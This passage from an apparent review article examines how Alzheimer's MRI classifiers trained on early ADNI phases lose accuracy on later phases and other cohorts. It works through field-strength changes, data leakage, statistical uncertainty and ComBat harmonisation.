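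If it is correct, the real sensitivity can be recovered. The network trained on ADNI1 detected about 87% of AD patients in ADNI1, 81% in ADNI2 and 64% in ADNI3, while its specificity stayed between 93% and 98%. Of the 45 AD patients in ADNI3, it would have missed about 16, and the network trained on ADNI2 would have missed about seven.

Every ADNI1 training scan was made at 1.5T, so this loss can't come from the network having learned to use field strength as a shortcut to diagnosis. The difference in field strength between the training and test scans can't explain all of it either, because the network trained on ADNI2 lost more AUC on ADNI3, which uses the same field strength, than on ADNI1. If anything, changes in age and severity should have made ADNI3 easier to classify. Its AD patients scored slightly lower on the MMSE than those in ADNI1, and its controls were on average four years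 younger than its AD patients, whereas the two groups in ADNI1 were about the same age. With 45 AD patients, the AUC for ADNI3 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.06, which is too small to account for the whole drop from 0.984.

*Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis With Brain Structural MRI Using Multiview-Slice Attention* trained five kinds of classifier on ADNI2 and tested them on the earlier ADNI1 scans. All five performed significantly worse on ADNI1, where their AUCs ranged from 0.774 for a support vector machine to 0.912 for the best network. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the change in field strength from 3T to 1.5T. But Zhang and colleagues' network lost only 0.011 of AUC when going from 3T to 1.5T, so the effect of changing field strength must depend on the classifier and on how researchers prepare the scans.

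ADNI2 does not seem inherently harder to classify than ADNI1, so greater difficulty probably does not explain a low score on the later phase. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports that the best networks trained and tested within a single phase reached 85 to 88% accuracy for AD in ADNI1 and 86 to 91% in ADNI2.

Neither cross-phase study tested predictions of who will progress from MCI to dementia, because the later phases had too few suitable cases. *A robust and interpretable machine learning approach using multimodal biological data* applied a model trained on ADNI-GO/2 to 115 new ADNI3 participants and classed 56 of them as declining, but these participants had only a baseline diagnosis, so the predictions could not be checked against later diagnoses.

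Other papers may contain cross-phase tests that readers cannot recognise. *The effect of data augmentation and 3D-CNN depth on Alzheimer's Disease detection* (2023) criticises one paper for claiming to use 6,625 images from ADNI3 while describing, in the same section, a download of 1,290 images from ADNI1.

### Training year by year

Shah and colleagues divided their ADNI scans by acquisition year instead of by phase. They trained a vision transformer on scans from up to 2010, then continued training it on those from 2011, 2012, 2013, and 2014 onwards, testing it on every period after each stage. They plot the accuracies but don't list them. They describe the curve for the first period as falling roughly steadily, and interpret this as a failure to generalise to later years.

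They think the network failed because it had learned to use differences in age and sex between the diagnostic groups of the first period, and these differences later changed. They compared the ordinary network with two versions that had an extra step to remove the influence of age and sex from its internal features. One used an existing method, P-MDN, and the other used their own, R-MDN. The table shows the squared distance correlation between the features and these two variables after the last stage of training. Zero means the features are independent of age and sex.

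| Network | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Corrected with P-MDN | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Corrected with R-MDN | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

R-MDN reduced the correlation in all three groups, although the value for AD in the uncorrected network varied widely (standard deviation 0.22). Shah and colleagues report that the network corrected with R-MDN did significantly better on later periods, while the other two had slightly higher average accuracy. They consider the lower average acceptable because the other networks gained accuracy by "cheating" with age and sex.

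The experiment did not correct for scanner, field strength or protocol, so it can't show whether they contributed to the decline. The features have low correlations with age and sex, but they could still contain scanner effects.

The mix of diagnoses could also produce much of the decline. The first period has almost no AD scans, and more than half of its scans are from people with MCI. If the network had learned to answer MCI every time, it would have been right on 56% of the scans up to 2010, then on 30%, 18%, 17% and 25% of those from the later periods. Its accuracy would also fall, even with no change in scanners, age or sex. The better results of the corrected network suggest that age and sex played some part. Recall for each diagnosis would show how large that part was, but the paper gives only accuracy.

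The paper also does not say whether each person's ADNI scans were all kept in either the training set or the test set, as they were in another experiment. If some people had scans in both sets, the scores on later years are probably inflated, and the true decline in performance on new patients could be steeper.

### Following ADNI1 volunteers into ADNI3 and ADNI4

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, tested across a much longer gap. They trained on 942 observations of 242 people in ADNI1, from 2005 to 2008, and tested on other ADNI1 observations and on rollover participants seen in ADNI3 (92 observations of 42 people) and ADNI4 (11 observations of 11 people). They defined their three classes by a clinical rating of memory and daily functioning, with the same cut-offs in every phase, so changes in ADNI's entry rules can't have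 changed what the labels mean.

The simplest network took a scan and the time it was taken as input. A general-purpose medical imaging model first turned the scan into numbers, which a smaller network reduced to 64. A second network, the meta-learner, also took the person's earlier scans and ratings from ADNI1 and used them to set the weights of its last layer for that person.

| Network | Measure | ADNI1 | ADNI3 | ADNI4 |
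|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scan | Macro-F1 | 48.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Single scan | ECE | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| With history | Macro-F1 | 50.8% | 27.1% | 25.9% |
| With history | ECE | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Hoffmann and Klein conclude that using a person's history makes predictions substantially better. However, the history-based network's scores on the later phases are exactly what it would have got by giving everyone the same label. Suppose a classifier assigns all n observations to a class that has m members. Precision for that class is m/n and recall is 1, so its F1 is 2m/(n + m). The other two classes have an F1 of zero, which gives:

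Macro-F1 = 2m / (3(n + m))

If the network assigned every scan to one class, 63 correct out of 92 would give a score of 27.10% for ADNI3, and seven correct out of 11 would give 25.93% for ADNI4. Both match the published scores to the second decimal. An accidental match is unlikely for ADNI3, since 62 correct would give 26.84% and 64 would give 27.35%. But other patterns of right and wrong answers can produce the same score, so only the individual predictions could prove that the network chose a single class every time.

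The paper's ADNI1 comparison includes a baseline that always chooses the most common class. It scored 19.60%, which is consistent with 107 correct out of 257. Hoffmann and Klein left this baseline out of the later comparisons because it is uninformative and can "appear competitive due to class imbalance". If the most common class was the one with 63 members in ADNI3 and seven in ADNI4, the baseline would have tied with their best network in both phases.

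The single-scan network did worse than chance. Its 5.56% on ADNI4 matches the score from assigning all 11 observations to a class with only one member. Whatever its exact predictions, it got only one of the 11 right, because two correct answers would have scored at least 10.26%. On ADNI3 it scored 6.03%. Assigning all 92 observations to one class can't produce exactly that score, but a class with nine members would give 5.94%.

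Random guessing among three classes would get about a third right, so the network must have predicted a rare class far too often. That class may have been AD, because ratings tend to worsen over time and a network that extrapolated this trend from 2008 to 2020 would predict severe dementia. But people who stay in a study for over a decade tend to be the healthy ones.

The main limitation of this experiment is the time input. The network was trained on times from a few years and had to extrapolate by about a decade or more, so it could have failed even if the later scans had looked just like the earlier ones. Hoffmann and Klein do not report a version without the time input, which would have separated the effect of extrapolation from the effect of changes in the scans.

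A simulation in the same study shows that accuracy can collapse without a change of scanner. The researchers generated artificial scans with lesions of different sizes, and a disease score that depended on lesion size and time. Accuracy was 78% within the training period and 14% outside it, although the same procedure generated all the images.

### Why a network can become overconfident over time

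Hoffmann and Klein also give a mathematical reason why confidence can grow as the time input moves away from the training years. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each one. If an input keeps growing in one direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class k at time t is a straight line:

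s_k(t) = v_k · t + a_k

The network turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the ratio between the probabilities of two classes depend on the difference between their scores:

P(k) / P(j) = exp((v_k − v_j) · t + a_k − a_j)

If the slopes v_k and v_j differ, the exponent grows without limit over time, and the probability of the class with the largest slope approaches one. For example, suppose two classes start with equal probability and have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 a year. The first class has a probability of 65% after three years, 88% after ten and 98% after twenty, whether or not the network has learned anything about those later years.

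Earlier researchers had proved that a network becomes more confident as all its inputs grow together. Hoffmann and Klein extend this result to the case in which time grows and the scan stays fixed. A fixed scan contributes a constant to the first layer, so the network behaves like a smaller one whose only input is time. The argument requires the slopes for time to differ between classes. A network that ignored time would have a slope of zero for every class and would not become more confident. The result does not apply to a classifier that receives only the scan, because a new scanner changes voxel values by a limited amount instead of pushing one input ever further from its training range.

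Based on the published numbers, the single-scan network was probably far from this limit, even in ADNI4. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The network was right on one of 11 observations (9%) and its ECE was 0.55, so its average confidence was at most 64%. That is much too high for a network that was nearly always wrong, but it is not close to certainty. Most of the rise in ECE came from the drop in accuracy.

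To improve calibration, Hoffmann and Klein averaged predictions over many plausible settings of the last layer's weights. These predictions differ more for data further from the training years, so the averaged probabilities become less extreme. For the history-based network, this lowered the ECE to 0.18 in both later phases without changing macro-F1. They chose the spread of the weights using a small fraction of the later data as well as the earlier data, so someone with only ADNI1 data might not get the same improvement.

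### A failed replication on ADNI3

It can be hard to tell a change in the data from a flaw in the original study, as a dispute over functional MRI shows. Functional MRI records a series of images that track blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. In *Analysis of Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, Odusami, Maskeliūnas and colleagues (2021) started with ResNet-18, a network trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on single slices of ADNI2's functional scans. They reported accuracies close to 100% on most of seven two-way comparisons, including 99.99% for early MCI against AD.

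Nicholas, To and colleagues (2022) repeated the method on ADNI3 in *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease*. They did not have the original code, so they rebuilt the network from its description and trained it on ADNI3 scans. The experiment tested whether the method would work again when retrained on later data, not whether the classifier trained on ADNI2 would work on ADNI3 scans.

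Nicholas and colleagues used 25 people from each diagnostic group, 17 for training and eight for testing. The median accuracy over the seven comparisons was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. When they divided the slices at random, so that one person's slices could appear in both training and test data, the median rose to 84%. They note that this split is invalid because the network can recognise people instead of disease. Odusami and colleagues had reported splitting by person, and Nicholas and colleagues say they can't explain the discrepancy between the two studies.

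The replication's own results for the valid split contain an error. With equal numbers of slices in the two groups, accuracy must be the average of sensitivity and specificity. For AD against CN, sensitivity was 23% and specificity was 33%, so accuracy should be 28%, but the paper reports 49%. The other six comparisons have the same problem. The replication clearly did not come close to the original result, but its exact accuracy is uncertain.

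In *Reply to Nicholas et al* (Odusami, Maskeliūnas and colleagues, 2022), the original researchers object that ADNI2 and ADNI3 used different protocols and that the two studies included different people. Their example is weak because it concerns the voxel size of diffusion MRI, which is a different type of scan. But the replication's data partly support the objection. Some of its functional scans contained 197 images and others 976, so it evidently combined scans from more than one protocol.

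In their reply, the original researchers also report a new run of their method on ADNI3, which reached 70.6% for early against late MCI and 77.3% for CN against early MCI. They say they could not reproduce the poor results of Nicholas and colleagues, and that their own results are in line with other high-performing studies. But these figures are 29 and 19 percentage points lower than the 99.5% and 96.5% that one version of their network had reached on the same two comparisons in ADNI2.

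The fall could reflect the change of protocol, the different participants, or an inflated result in the first study. To tell which, someone would have to run the same code on both phases, with no person's scans in both the training and test sets. Without that test, the dispute is stronger evidence that near-perfect ADNI results are fragile than that classifiers trained on ADNI2 fail on ADNI3 scans.

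### Results from other cohorts

Many more researchers have tested ADNI classifiers on data from other studies than on later phases of ADNI. Like a later phase, another cohort has different scanners and participants, and often a different diagnostic procedure. But the differences can be larger, and they do not depend on the acquisition year. These tests therefore indicate how much performance a classifier can lose when several things change at once, but not how much it loses per year.

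Classifiers that distinguish AD from CN often have only modest losses in performance. *Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* used 1,116 people from ADNI and 716 from the researchers' own multi-centre database. Accuracy was 92.1% within ADNI, 87% when they trained on ADNI and tested on their own data, and 86.1% the other way round. AUC fell from 0.941 within ADNI to about 0.91 in both cross-database tests.

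The errors changed more than the AUC did. The classifier trained on ADNI had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96% on the other database. The one trained on that database had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85% on ADNI. The two ranked patients about equally well, but in a clinic the first would miss more people with AD and the second would raise more false alarms.

*A reproducible 3D convolutional neural network with dual attention module* (2023) also found that performance held up across cohorts. Its network, trained on ADNI, was 86.3% accurate on AIBL, an Australian study of ageing, and 83.4% accurate on OASIS, a collection of brain scans from Washington University in the United States. Training on these two cohorts and testing on ADNI gave an accuracy of 85.4%. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 12% of the AIBL group had AD, so labelling everyone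 CN would have been about 88% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which is more informative here, was 84 to 85% in all three tests.

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), by a different group, reports a much worse result on OASIS for several networks trained on ADNI. Those that used the whole brain kept their balanced accuracy for AD against CN on AIBL but lost more than 0.15 on OASIS. Those that used only a selected region lost 0.04 to 0.05 on AIBL and 0.13 to 0.19 on OASIS. Two ADNI-trained networks can thus perform very differently on the same outside cohort, presumably because their developers chose different network designs, processing or participants.

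Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*, reviewed earlier external tests and found that performance drops ranged from minor to severe. Performance seemed to drop less when the new cohort's entry criteria were similar to those of the training data. Their own test of ADNI-trained classifiers on patients from Dutch memory clinics illustrates why a good external score can be hard to interpret. In ADNI, the AD and CN groups both averaged about 74 to 75 years old. In the Dutch data, the AD patients averaged 73 and the comparison group, people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment, averaged 63. A ten-year age gap makes the two groups' brains easier to tell apart, which could offset some of the loss from unfamiliar scanners.

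Models tend to lose more performance on new cohorts when the task is harder. The whole-brain networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* lost more than 0.20 of balanced accuracy on AIBL when they predicted progression from MCI, but lost little there when they separated AD from CN. Hüppi, Langer and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, used MRI measurements and demographic and clinical data to predict how fast people's test scores would worsen. Within ADNI, their models explained 33% or 41% of the variation, depending on the test. Across ADNI and OASIS-3, a later OASIS release, they explained 18 to 35%. Differences in the distribution of decline between the cohorts did not account for the loss. These models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the problem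 is not confined to deep networks.

In *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify people as CN, MCI or AD, using 4,647 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which pools data from US research centres. Its average macro-F1 was 0.487 on ADNI, 0.557 on AIBL and 0.505 on OASIS-3. Without a comparable score on new people from the training cohort, these figures do not show how much of the error came from changing cohorts and how much from the difficulty of the task. But they are far better than always guessing the same class, which would score at most 0.23 on this ADNI sample. Moving to different scanners and participants therefore need not cause a collapse like the one in Hoffmann and Klein's experiment.

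Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, came closer to isolating the effect of the images. They trained networks to reproduce a neuroradiologist's rating of shrinkage in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, and used 3,117 scans from research cohorts and memory clinics. Because the label described the image, differences in how clinics diagnose dementia could not affect it. The networks did well on scans with protocols similar to those in the training data, but substantially worse on clinical scans with visibly different tissue contrast. Training on a wider range of scanners and protocols improved the results on unfamiliar scans. Because ADNI tries to keep its protocol similar from phase to phase, a classifier trained on its earlier scans should perform better on its later ones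 than on scans from an ordinary hospital, which does not set up its scanners to match ADNI's.

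## Telling the causes apart

ADNI1 and ADNI2 enrolled different people under different rules, so a difference in results between them does not by itself show that the scanners were the cause. Researchers often attribute such differences to the scanners. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they trained on ADNI2 than on ADNI1, and put this down mainly to the stronger signal of 3T scans. *Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis With Brain Structural MRI Using Multiview-Slice Attention* also attributes its classifiers' losses on ADNI1 to field strength. The difference Zhang and colleagues found was statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not separate the effect of the scanners from that of enrollment.

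*Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* found higher balanced accuracy at 3T than at 1.5T in every comparison, and describes this as unsurprising because 3T scans should have less noise. The gap was 1 to 3 percentage points for AD against CN, but 6 to 9 points for stable against progressive MCI. Recruitment could explain the larger gap for MCI, because the 3T scans came from ADNI-GO/2, whose milder MCI cases may be easier to tell from progressors on any scanner. Macdonald and colleagues compared scans of the same people at both field strengths and found no evidence that 3T separated AD from controls better.

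### Age, year and birth year

Adjusting for age does not solve the problem, because of a simple identity:

acquisition year = birth year + age

Each of the three can affect a scan. People's brains shrink as they age, scanners change with the calendar year, and people born in different decades differ in education and health. Suppose each has a straight-line effect on a classifier's AD score S:

S = a · age + p · year + c · birth year

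Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p changes the score by k · (age − year + birth year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the data equally well, and collecting more scans does not help tell them apart.

Take an invented rollover participant, a woman born in 1932. ADNI scans her at 1.5T in 2007, when she is 75, and at 3T in 2019, when she is 87. Her AD score rises by 12 points, or one point a year. Ageing could account for all of it. Or ageing could add 1.5 points a year while newer scanners take away 0.5. Other participants seem to offer a way out:

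| Comparison | Effect measured, per year |
|---|---|
| The woman in 2007 and in 2019 | a + p |
| A man aged 87 in 2007 and the woman aged 87 in 2019 | p + c |
| The woman aged 87 and a man aged 75, both in 2019 | a − c |

But the last row is the first minus the second, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. The analyst has to assume a third, for example that birth year has no effect (c = 0). That assumption is doubtful in ADNI, which changed whom it recruited. Time in the study causes the same problem, because acquisition year is the year of joining plus the time since then.

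The identity makes only straight-line trends impossible to separate. If scores jump in the month when a site replaces its scanner, ageing is a poor explanation because it is gradual. Researchers can also replace the year in their analysis with what changed, such as field strength. ADNI used both 1.5T and 3T scanners in 2012, so field strength and year are not interchangeable, but comparing that year's two groups still requires adjusting for age.

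Rollover participants are most useful when their scans are close together, because a short gap limits the effect of ageing. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026), which matches scans of the same person across datasets, found 277 people with scans in both ADNI1 and ADNI2. It used pairs from 227 of them, taken within three years of each other where possible. But ADNI2 kept people from ADNI1 on 1.5T scanners, so most of these pairs probably do not capture the move to 3T.

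### The same person on two scanners

The age problem nearly disappears when the same person has two scans a few weeks apart. In *Effects of hardware heterogeneity on the performance of SVM Alzheimer's disease classifier*, Abdulkadir, Mortamet and colleagues (2011) ran a linear support vector machine on such pairs. They used data from 417 ADNI1 participants, 226 CN and 191 with AD. Everyone had a 1.5T scan, and 101 also had a 3T scan, with the two scans 24 days apart on average. The classifier turned a map of each person's grey matter into a decision value that was positive for AD, negative for CN, and further from zero for greater confidence.

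Two scans from the same machine gave very similar decision values and generally the same label. Changing the field strength caused more variation, but it did not shift the values on average, and the spread was similar for AD and CN. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that pooling scans from different scanners is reasonable, but that a change of hardware can change an individual's diagnosis. Their summary does not include the percentage of diagnoses that changed.

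In *Enhancing magnetic resonance imaging-driven Alzheimer's disease classification performance using generative adversarial learning*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2021) used even more pairs, from 151 ADNI participants, to train a network that makes 1.5T scans resemble 3T scans. They do not report how often a classifier labeled a person's two real scans differently.

That rate matters because accuracy can hide it. Suppose 14 people in 100 get a different label at 3T than at 1.5T. If seven move from CN to AD and seven from AD to CN, the totals stay the same, although one patient in seven has a diagnosis that depends on the scanner. If 12 move from AD to CN and only two the other way, the change of scanner has probably lowered the scores. McNemar's test distinguishes these cases using only the people whose label changed, u in one direction and v in the other:

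χ² = (u − v)² / (u + v)

The result is 0 for the even split and 7.1 for the uneven one. A value as large as 7.1 would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

Some labels would change even if people were rescanned on the same scanner. Comparing ADNI1's back-to-back scans would show how many, and *Test-Retest Reliability of a New Medial Temporal Atrophy Morphological Metric* assembled such pairs for 759 people on more than 50 scanners. If six people in 100 change label between repeat scans, only about eight of the 14 changes above are due to the scanner. Even eight is probably an overestimate, because moving to another scanner also changes head position, which itself affects brain measurements.

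The paired scans also differ in more than field strength. Abdulkadir and colleagues list voxels of 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.2 mm at 1.5T and 1 × 1 × 1.2 mm at 3T, so the 3T voxels are 36% smaller by volume. The timing settings differed too. A classifier that stays accurate across this change could still fail on ADNI3 scans, which came from newer machines with different settings.

Comparing ADNI-GO/2's standard and accelerated scans holds even more constant, since both come from one scanner in one session. Manning and colleagues had usable pairs from 840 people (231 CN, 310 with early MCI, 173 with late MCI and 126 with AD). They compared brain volumes and did not run a classifier, but anyone with a trained classifier could run it on these pairs. If 5% of the 840 people changed label between scans, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.7% to 6.7%, which is precise enough to be useful.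 The main weakness is that the standard scan always came first and had more movement, so some label changes could reflect movement instead of acceleration.

### Comparing new recruits and reweighting diagnoses

To study the effect of changes in recruitment, which pairs cannot show, researchers can compare new recruits of the same age and diagnosis in different phases, such as CN volunteers who joined at age 72 in 2006 and those who joined at the same age in 2018. Using only first visits avoids the effects of dropout and of ageing within the study. Choosing recruits from ADNI2 and ADNI3 also keeps the field strength at 3T.

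The two groups still differ in birth year, and may differ in other ways even when they share a diagnostic label. This is a particular problem for MCI because ADNI widened its definition. ADNI has kept the same story recall test, so researchers could apply ADNI1's cut-off to later recruits and exclude those who would not have qualified. This would remove much of the concept shift, but not differences in health, education or ethnicity.

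Another option is to reweight the later data to match the earlier mix of diagnoses. Each scan with diagnosis y gets the weight

w(y) = P_old(y) / P_new(y)

The shares below come from the scans Shah and colleagues used. The recall figures are invented, and only AD recall gets worse.

| Diagnosis | Share in 2012 | Share from 2014 | Weight | Recall in 2012 | Recall from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
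| CN | 58.8% | 68.4% | 0.86 | 90% | 90% |
| MCI | 17.8% | 25.5% | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| AD | 23.4% | 6.1% | 3.84 | 70% | 40% |

The classifier became much worse at detecting AD, but ordinary accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 76.8% because the later data contained few AD scans. With the later scans reweighted, accuracy fell to 71.2%.

Reweighting makes the result less certain, because 36 AD scans now determine nearly a quarter of it. It fails for the scans up to 2010, because each of the six AD scans would need a weight of about 14 to match the 2012 mix. Reweighting also corrects only for prevalence shift. If the later AD patients are younger or less impaired, that difference will still affect the weighted accuracy.

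The table summarises what each comparison can isolate.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What changes | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person at 1.5T and 3T | Composition and diagnosis | Scanner and settings | ADNI1's 3T scans resemble later ones |
| Standard and accelerated scan | Composition, diagnosis and scanner | Acceleration | Scan order and movement have little effect |
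| New recruits matched on age and diagnosis | Age and prevalence | Scanner, and any unmatched traits | People with the same label are alike in both phases |
| Later data reweighted by diagnosis | Prevalence | Everything else | People within each diagnosis are alike, if the rest is blamed on scanners |

### How to run a time-split test

A time-split test measures the total loss in performance on later scans, which these comparisons can then help to explain. A sound version has six steps:

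1. **Choose the cut-off date before training.** A researcher who tries several dates can pick the one with the most striking result. Wen (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks*, set the test data aside at the very start and used only the rest to choose between models. The later scans need the same treatment.
2. **Split by person.** Nobody in the later test set should have contributed an earlier scan to training. Rollover participants need their own test, with their early scans left out. The rule also covers borrowed models: Hoffmann and Klein avoided general-purpose imaging models that had been trained on ADNI, since these might already have learned from the test scans.
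3. **Fix the sample and the labels.** Bhat and colleagues took one scan per person, from the earliest available visit, and divided the people by diagnosis and field strength before any modelling. Their split was random with respect to time, but the same precautions work with a cut-off date.
4. **Train a second classifier on a random mix of years.** It should have as many training examples of each diagnosis as the classifier trained on early scans, and researchers should test both on the same later people. The difference between them is the cost of having no recent training data.
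5. **Report recall by phase, scanner and diagnosis, with the number of people in each group.** The report should also include a constant guess, which gives everyone the most common label.
6. **Give confidence intervals.** These should treat the person, not the scan, as the unit.

Equal-sized training sets matter in step 4 because accuracy depends heavily on the number of training examples. Abdulkadir and colleagues' classifier averaged 72% accuracy with 10 people per diagnosis and 84% with 95, whether or not the data included 3T scans. A classifier trained on a small early sample could therefore look outdated when it only had too few examples.

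### The uncertainty in a test set of 92

Hoffmann and Klein's ADNI3 test set had 92 observations. If their history-based network gave everyone the same label, as its macro-F1 suggests, it got 63 right, so its accuracy p was 63/92, or 68.5%. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives this 95% interval, with z = 1.96 and n = 92:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

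= (0.706 ± 0.097) / 1.042

The interval of 58% to 77% is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes, but always guessing the same class could do just as well.

The true uncertainty is larger, since the 92 observations come from only 42 people. In the extreme case, the network is either always right or always wrong about a given person, so there are only 42 independent results and the interval widens to about 53 to 80%. A better method is to draw 42 people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's scans, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these accuracies form the interval.

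For the 11 people in ADNI4, seven correct answers would give an interval of 35 to 85%, which is too wide to show whether performance changed between ADNI3 and ADNI4. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points at this accuracy would take about 920 people, more than the 692 who joined in ADNI3. ADNI data alone can therefore reveal a large loss in a single phase, but a small one would be hard to measure. Comparing two classifiers on the same people, as in step 4, is usually more precise.

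### How leakage hides or exaggerates a time effect

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the classifier during training, usually because the same person appears in both the training and test sets. Fung, Guan and colleagues (2019) measured its effect in *Alzheimer's Disease Brain MRI Classification*, using 2,731 ADNI scans of 657 people. They trained networks to distinguish CN, MCI and AD, splitting the same data in three ways and testing on 657 scans each time.

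| Split | Accuracy, single slices | Accuracy, whole volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by scan | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| Each person's last visit for testing | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| By person | 51.7% | 52.4% |

Accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points in tests on new people. In one such test of the whole-volume network, 279 of the 657 scans were MCI, so labeling every scan MCI would have given 42% accuracy. The network's accuracy was only about ten points higher.

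The last-visit split is a limited test of how the passage of time affects performance. Each person's training scans are older than the test scan, and the result suggests that time lowers performance by one or two points. But the network was trained on earlier scans of every person tested, and only 52 of the 657 had a new diagnosis at the last visit. Repeating each person's previous diagnosis would have been right 92% of the time, without using the new scan.

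When Fung and colleagues tested only the 52 people whose diagnosis had changed, accuracy dropped to about 54%. They take this as a sign that the network was recognising individual brains. It must also have been doing something else, because repeating the previous diagnosis would have been wrong for all 52. But 54% is close to the accuracy on new people, so the extra 30 points seem to have come mostly from people whose diagnosis had stayed the same.

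Leakage can hide a time effect. Suppose 90% of the people in a test set also appear in the training set, and the classifier is 85% accurate on them in any year. On new people, its accuracy falls from 60% in the early years to 50% in the later ones. Overall accuracy then falls by only one point, from 82.5% to 81.5%, even though accuracy on new people fell by ten.

Leakage can also create an apparent time effect. If researchers split the early scans at random but test later scans only on new recruits, leakage inflates only the early score. With results like those Fung and colleagues reported, accuracy would appear to drop from 84% to 52% even if nothing had changed over time.

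A test doesn't measure performance on new patients if it includes people from the training set, even if their scans were taken years apart or on different scanners. Fung and colleagues point to a 2018 paper by a different Wang that reported 97.2% accuracy but treated scans of one person more than three years apart as coming from different people. *Deep learning-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Turrisi, Verri and Barla, 2024) used ADNI1's 1.5T scans for training and 80 of ADNI1's 3T scans as an external test. ADNI1's 3T volunteers also had 1.5T scans, so researchers running such a test need to remove those people from training.

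Leakage is worst when classifiers work on single slices, because neighbouring slices of one brain look nearly the same. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, by Yagis and colleagues, lists several studies that split their data by slice, including four with accuracies of 95 to 98% from samples of 36 to 200 people. A review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reports that in Yagis and colleagues' own experiment, accuracy on one dataset was 94% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person. The review found that only two of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible results.

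Leakage has remained a problem. Wen found possible leakage in more than half of the surveyed papers on convolutional networks. A more recent review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reports that about 31% of its studies used slices or patches, and that few of those using convolutional networks said whether they had split the data by person. Altered copies of scans are commonly used to enlarge training sets, and the review warns against making them before splitting the data, because copies of one scan can then end up on both sides of the split.

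Many papers omit the details needed to check for a time effect. Of the 11 ADNI studies that Turrisi and colleagues examined, eight omitted the ADNI phase, ten the visit the scans came from, and three the field strength. Only one shared its code, and none was fully reproducible. Readers of most of these studies cannot tell which years the training scans came from, so they cannot repeat the test with a cut-off date on the same data.

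## Removing scanner differences from the data

Harmonisation is meant to remove the scanner's effect from existing scans or measurements. *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as mapping data from several scanners into one common form, so that researchers can analyse them as if they came from one machine. Harmonisation addresses only acquisition shift, not changes in recruitment or diagnosis. Jack and colleagues report that ADNI4 will examine such methods.

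All harmonisation assumes that scanner effects can be separated from biology. That is fairly easy when the same people have been scanned on both machines. Most ADNI scans have no such pair, so researchers have to infer the scanner's effect by comparing different people, and the method needs a rule for deciding which differences are technical. The most widely used method is ComBat. According to *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024), it treats all variation that sites do not share as unwanted. Researchers can exempt named characteristics such as age and sex, but ComBat treats any other difference between two scanners' volunteers as a scanner effect.

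### ComBat

Geneticists developed ComBat for gene measurements that laboratories had processed in batches. In brain imaging it usually works on a table of volumes or thicknesses. For scanner i, person j and measurement v, the model is:

y_ijv = α_v + X_ij · β_v + γ_iv + δ_iv · ε_ijv

Here α_v is the overall average, X_ij holds the characteristics to preserve, and β_v holds their effects. The scanner adds or subtracts the location shift γ_iv, and widens or narrows the spread of values by the scale factor δ_iv. The last term, ε_ijv, is the remaining variation between people.

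Xin, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites*, set out the procedure in three steps. The first is a regression that estimates α_v, β_v and the typical spread σ_v, and turns each measurement into a standard score:

z_ijv = (y_ijv − α_v − X_ij · β_v) / σ_v

On a scanner with no effect, these scores average zero and have a standard deviation of one.

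The second step estimates the shift and scale for each scanner. The obvious estimate of the hippocampal shift is the average hippocampal score on that scanner, but this is unreliable when few people were scanned there. ComBat therefore pools across measurements. It treats one scanner's shifts in different regions as draws from a bell curve with mean m_i and variance τ_i², and takes a weighted average:

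γ*_iv = w · (average score) + (1 − w) · m_i, where w = n_i τ_i² / (n_i τ_i² + δ_iv²)

Suppose the hippocampus averages 0.50 on a scanner whose typical shift across regions is 0.10, with τ_i² = 0.04 and δ_iv = 1. With four people scanned, w is 0.14 and the estimated shift is 0.16. With 100 people, w is 0.80 and the estimate rises to 0.42. ComBat pools the scale factors in a similar way.

The third step removes the estimated shift and scale and returns to the original units:

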